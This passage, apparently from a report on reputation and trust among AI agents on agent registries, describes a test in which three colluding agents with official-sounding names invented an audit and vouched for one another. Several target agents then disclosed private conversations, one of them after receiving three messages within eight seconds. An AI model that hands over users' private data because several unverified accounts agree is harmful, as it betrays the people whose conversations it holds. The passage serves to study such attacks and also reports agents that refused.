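In another test, the attacker needed no established reputation. It registered three agents with official-sounding names. All three told each target about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as auditors who could confirm it. Many agents complied. One disclosed details of five private conversations after hearing from all three accounts within eight seconds. Others refused, including one that replied that agreement among several accounts was not a credential.

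Neither these tests nor the studies of ERC-8004 document a deployed agent that earned a good reputation through real work and then abused it. Such a case would be hard to find in the registry, which does not verify the quality or value of an agent's work. On each of the three networks, at most 1.3 per cent of ratings point to a payment or a task, so an investigator could rarely tell whether an agent had earned its reputation before it defected.
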